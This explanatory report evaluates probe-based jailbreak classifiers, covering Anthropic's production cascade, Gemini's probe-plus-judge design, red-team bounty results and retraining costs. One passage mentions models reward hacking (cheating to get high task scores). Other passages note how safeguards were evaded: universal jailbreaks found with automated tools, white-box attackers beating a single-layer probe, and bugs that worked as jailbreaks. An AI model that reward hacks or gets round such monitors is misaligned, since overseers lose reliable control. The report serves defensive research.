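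The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of guard models. The eightfold saving comes from replacing the first guard model with a probe. In the older cascade, the first guard model checks everything, using about a third as much compute as the second would, and the second checks about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second guard model on everything. A probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly one-eighth of the older cascade's. The larger saving over the exchange classifier also reflects newer guard models and more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

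The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, a drop of 87%. But when the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The single-exchange classifier and the cascade of guard models both refused less than the production system, and neither uses a probe. Differences this small may come from changes in traffic or in the protected model rather than from the classifiers.

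Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None of their methods got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is a strong result because the attackers could adjust their methods after each refusal and had a financial reason to keep trying.

This result is weaker evidence that the probe improved security. If the new system had the same vulnerability rate as the earlier cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the much higher rate of the oldest system, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The team also changed the protected model, four of the eight questions, and the payment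 rules between some campaigns. The clearest gain over the earlier cascade is therefore that the new system uses one-eighth of the compute, with no sign of weaker protection.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. People in the bounty programme found none that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of guard models either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

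Attackers who get past a classifier may also get a less useful reply. The team measured how two attack methods affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, the team expects attackers to find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's hidden states is much harder than manipulating its output. The red-teaming results are compatible with this but don't test it directly, because the attackers faced a combined system and had only API access. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Sentinel, attackers who knew the detector's weights and threshold got past its single-layer version every time. Keeping a probe's weights secret may therefore matter, and there is no good reason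 to assume that hidden states are safe from manipulation.

### Gemini's cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested cascades on their cyberattack data, using their rolling attention probe followed by a Gemini model prompted to judge the request. At first, they sent a request to Gemini if its probe score was within a set distance of the probe's usual threshold. They then set the upper and lower limits of this range separately, which lets the operator treat likely misses and likely false alarms differently.

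The best cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of requests to Flash. Its weighted error was lower than the probe's alone (2.6%) or Flash's alone (2.0%). The team also reports a lower error than Flash's at about one-fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and most overlap, so the results are much stronger evidence for the saving than for the small gain in accuracy.

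Sending more requests to the judge eventually increased the error, because the judge began replacing decisions that the probe had made with high confidence, and it did worse than the probe on those requests. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Their study covers only requests, so it doesn't show whether the same probes could detect harm partway through a reply.

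### Safeguards and products later in 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was using probes as part of its safeguards, to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two versions of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

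When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards were deliberately cautious and sometimes flagged harmless requests. It planned to reduce these false positives after launch. A flagged request could receive a reply from Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, which makes false positives less disruptive for users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus.

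The figure is compatible with a much higher false-alarm rate than the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If each session had 20 requests, 5% of sessions had at least one switch, and requests triggered switches independently, about 0.26% of requests would trigger one. The comparison suggests that an operator may accept more false alarms when a model has more dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that the classifiers became less accurate, because the two systems cover different topics. The Fable figures cover the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much the probes contribute.

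Companies that specialise in monitoring, such as Zenity, are developing probes too. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. Goodfire says this monitoring is efficient enough to run in real time and at scale. But reward hacking is the model's own misbehaviour, not a response to a harmful request, so detecting it is not evidence that a probe can detect jailbreaks.

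Booth also describes how Goodfire used a probe's signal to penalise cheating during training. Unlike adding a plug-in classifier, this changes the model and may change the hidden states that the probe relies on. Operators who use both techniques should retest their monitoring probes after such training.

### Retraining and access

A probe needs retraining whenever the protected model changes. Anthropic's team, for example, used hidden states from Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. Each time, the operator has to compute new hidden states for the training data, fit new weights and set a new threshold. If the system combines the two scores, the weights for combining them may also need to change.

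Fitting a linear probe takes little compute, but handling its training data can be difficult. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from 46 layers with 4,096 entries each take up about 377 kilobytes per token. For 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens, the total is about 38 terabytes, compared with 0.8 terabytes for a single layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute the hidden states during training than to store and reload them. They used each set of hidden states to train several versions of the probe at once.

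The rest of the system also needs maintenance. During development and red-teaming, the team found software bugs that worked as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound. It recommends testing the complete system, from prompt to refusal. It also recommends repeating human red-teaming regularly, because developers who rely only on automated tests may fit the classifier to a limited set of attacks.

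Operators who can't access the main model's hidden states can run each request through a small open-weight model and apply a probe to that model's hidden states instead, as Hidden State Guard does. This takes about as much compute as running a guard model of the same size. The probe may also miss an attack in a language or code that the main model can process but the small model can't.

Results from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give another reason to prefer a guard model here. They found that a linear probe performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model. If that ratio held for a stand-in with 4 billion parameters, its probe would perform about as well as a dedicated classifier with 80 million. Fine-tuning the whole stand-in as a guard model would probably detect jailbreaks better and take almost the same compute to run. A stand-in with probes makes more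 sense when an operator needs many detectors for different kinds of harm, because they can all use the same hidden states.
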